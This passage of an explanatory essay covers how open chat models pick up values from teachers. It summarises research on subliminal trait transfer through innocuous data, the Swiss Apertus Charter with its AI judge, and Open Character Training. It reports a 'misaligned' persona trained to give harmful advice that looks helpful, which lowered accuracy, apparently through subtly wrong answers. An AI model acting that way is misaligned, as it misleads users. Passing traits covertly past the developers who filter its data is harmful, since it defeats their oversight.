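Later experiments mostly support this condition. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports results for Qwen and Llama students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers trained OLMo and Qwen models on each other's numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) replaces the numbers with ordinary answers to Alpaca's instructions, written by a Qwen teacher that had learned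 to count letters in words.

| Experiment | Trait | Student with the teacher's base | Student with another base |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | Names the cat | 57% to 80% | A few percent (0% before) |
| *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Qwen to OLMo | Names the cat | – | 1.7% (1.5% before) |
| *Beyond Owls* | Counts letters correctly | 59.8% (27.3% before) | 9.5% (9.8% before) |

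The condition has exceptions, as the Llama student's few percent shows. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer between base models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. Other researchers have found that traits transfer between model families more easily through natural language than through numbers.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation), but not when they trained the whole model. Its size depended on how many weights they added. Before training, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50.4% of answers with a moderate number of added weights and 10.3% with the largest number. The effect mostly disappeared when the researchers changed the system prompt between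 training and testing.

### What this means for a LLaMA student of GPT-4

Strong subliminal learning is unlikely here because GPT-4 and LLaMA have different base models and the developers of Alpaca and Vicuna trained all of LLaMA's weights. Alpaca and Vicuna probably picked up OpenAI's values mostly from the visible content of the answers, which a developer could read, filter or replace. Some values could still transfer through harmless-looking text, because the studies of opinions and caution found such transfer and traits can cross between model families through natural language. No published experiment has tested this with GPT-4 and LLaMA.

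Self-alignment comes much closer to the conditions for subliminal learning. Dromedary's developers trained LLaMA on its own answers, and Hugging Face's constitutional recipe trained Mistral 7B on answers from its chat version. A developer using this recipe could remove every questionable sentence from those answers and still pass on the chat version's hidden traits. But the developer can download and examine the chat version, which isn't possible with GPT-4.

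### Apertus: values written in Switzerland

In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. EPFL's announcement of a later version, *Apertus 1.5*, describes a long-term aim of "sovereign" AI infrastructure as an alternative to proprietary models. Unlike most developers of open chat models, the Apertus team did its own pretraining, so it also controlled the base model.

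Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that ordinary preference data doesn't account for the values of a particular population, so they wrote the Swiss AI Charter, with 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional traditions such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Some articles, such as those on accuracy and preventing harm, could come from any AI company, but others are more distinctive. Article 7, for example, places consensus above "winner-take-all outcomes" and gradual steps above radical change.

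The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents to check the Charter. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% agreed that chatbots should follow each article. This is limited evidence for the Charter, because few people would object to a polite and accurate chatbot, and the residents were judging a finished text. Their ranking of the articles by importance, in a second task, is more informative. They ranked using verified facts first and collective decision-making, the most distinctively Swiss article, among the lowest. Hernández-Cano and colleagues plan to open the Charter to wider participation.

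### The model that applied the Charter

The Apertus team wrote the principles, but Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, applied them.

1. Qwen3-32B sorted the training prompts and labelled some as ideologically controversial. With additions from two other collections, this gave 72,698 prompts.
2. Five models from Meta and Alibaba answered these prompts, some of them while playing a persona based on the Charter. Apertus added ten answers of its own to each.
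3. Qwen3-32B read the whole Charter and scored each answer from 1 to 9, with the instruction "Don't think or explain." It then compared the five best answers in pairs.
4. The team trained Apertus to favour answers with high scores. The reward for an answer was the share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher, so one that matched or beat nine of them earned 0.9.

Under the Charter, for example, an assistant should avoid taking sides too soon, but the researchers used Qwen3-32B to judge which answers complied. To test its judgement, they had it make good answers progressively worse, with flaws such as factual errors, bad grammar and faulty logic, then checked whether its scores fell. This shows that Qwen3-32B can recognise a bad answer, but not that it understands Swiss neutrality or applies it equally to questions about Switzerland and China.

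Apertus also learned from OpenAI's models before the team used the Charter scores. Its fine-tuning data had about 4.2 million examples, of which 298,556 came from WildChat and 226 were about the Charter. The team removed names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" from training examples, partly so that Apertus wouldn't copy other models' style. Like Hartford's deletions, this targeted specific words and left the opinions around them in the data. Meanwhile, the team's licence rules kept prompts from No Robots, Hugging Face's human-written dataset, out of the preference stage.

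If Bhatia and colleagues' findings hold for Apertus, its opinions may come more from this fine-tuning data than from the Charter. The Charter training could still have changed those opinions if the high-scoring and low-scoring answers took different positions. That is more likely here than in UltraFeedback, because the team had models answer controversial questions as personas with many different points of view.

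Even so, the Apertus team had much more control than a developer who copied ChatGPT. Anyone can read the Charter, change an article and rerun the same judge, or replace the judge.

In 2026 the developers released Apertus 1.5, which follows the Charter more closely than the earlier version, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the documentation page for the smaller model, lists "open values" alongside open weights and open data. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that Apertus had reached four million downloads by September, but that weaknesses on important tasks made it less competitive. The team's strict data policy may explain some of the weakness. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter model, removing data with unsuitable licences lowered the average benchmark score from 0.443 to 0.417.

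### Training a character

Few groups can pretrain a model as the Swiss did. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) developed a way to change the values of existing chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas. Most of these personas have a particular manner, such as sarcastic or poetic. Three are closer to values: "flourishing" puts the good of humanity first, "loving" cares for all living beings, and "misaligned" gives harmful advice that looks helpful.

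The method combines distillation with self-alignment. GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, first answered prompts in character with the constitution in its context. The student answered the same prompts without the constitution and was trained with DPO to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. The student then generated its own training data, which consisted of 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues added this second stage partly because of Cloud's finding that traits pass easily between models with the same origin.

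The self-generated data made the character more stable. The researchers started a conversation with an ordinary answer from the original model, asked the trained model to continue, and checked whether a classifier could still identify the persona.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answers only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Teacher's answers, then self-generated data | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

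(These are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.)

The method also made different models more alike. The researchers ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model adopted them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the "loving" constitution. Training on this short text had largely replaced the character that Meta, Alibaba and Google had given their models. This weakens Hartford's claim that developers must start from a model without values, since all three already had values.

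The depth of the change is less certain. When the researchers asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused, and so did the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions, each in its own style. Hugging Face's sarcastic constitution had also mainly changed the tone of refusals. But the "misaligned" constitution clearly changed the content of answers. It lowered Llama's score on MMLU from 67.4% to 53.9%, probably because the model had learned to give subtly wrong answers. The main tests measured traits such as "supportive" or "pedantic", so they don't show whether a constitution can change a model's position on immigration.

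Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air both to teach the students and to judge which traits they had adopted, and acknowledged that this might be circular. American agencies accused several Chinese companies of distilling American models, including Z.AI, which made GLM 4.5 Air, and Alibaba, which made the judge for Apertus. If the accusations are right and cover GLM 4.5 Air and the Apertus judge, American companies' choices may still have influenced both projects through those models.

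### Was it better to inherit OpenAI's values than to have none?

Small teams benefited in some ways from inheriting a teacher's values. A handful of students building a chatbot in 2023 had no specialists to decide how it should respond to someone planning suicide or asking about explosives, but OpenAI had already worked on such questions. Vicuna's developers inherited some of OpenAI's decisions by training on ShareGPT conversations. Otherwise, small teams would often have had no policy on these questions, as was the case with Alpaca and Zephyr. Even the safe answers that Bianchi and colleagues added to Alpaca's data came from an OpenAI model.

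The drawback was that OpenAI's unstated choices ended up in many models at once. Hartford listed six open chatbots with inherited alignment, though one of them, Alpaca, had inherited little of OpenAI's caution. A user who disliked how one chatbot handled a subject might have found the others much the same. Some of the inherited opinions may have been unintentional. For example, OpenAI probably never intended to make models trained on Alpaca's data more supportive of immigration.

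By 2025 developers could write their own values and apply them without a proprietary model, but the Apertus and character-training teams still relied on another company's model to interpret those values. The Apertus team could have asked Swiss residents to judge the answers instead. One comparison for each of the 72,698 controversial prompts would have cost about $22,000 at the 30 cents per comparison that Stanford researchers paid in 2023. Swiss wages and the time needed to read the Charter carefully might have multiplied that several times, but the total would probably still have been small compared with the cost of training the model, which used as many as 4,096 processors.
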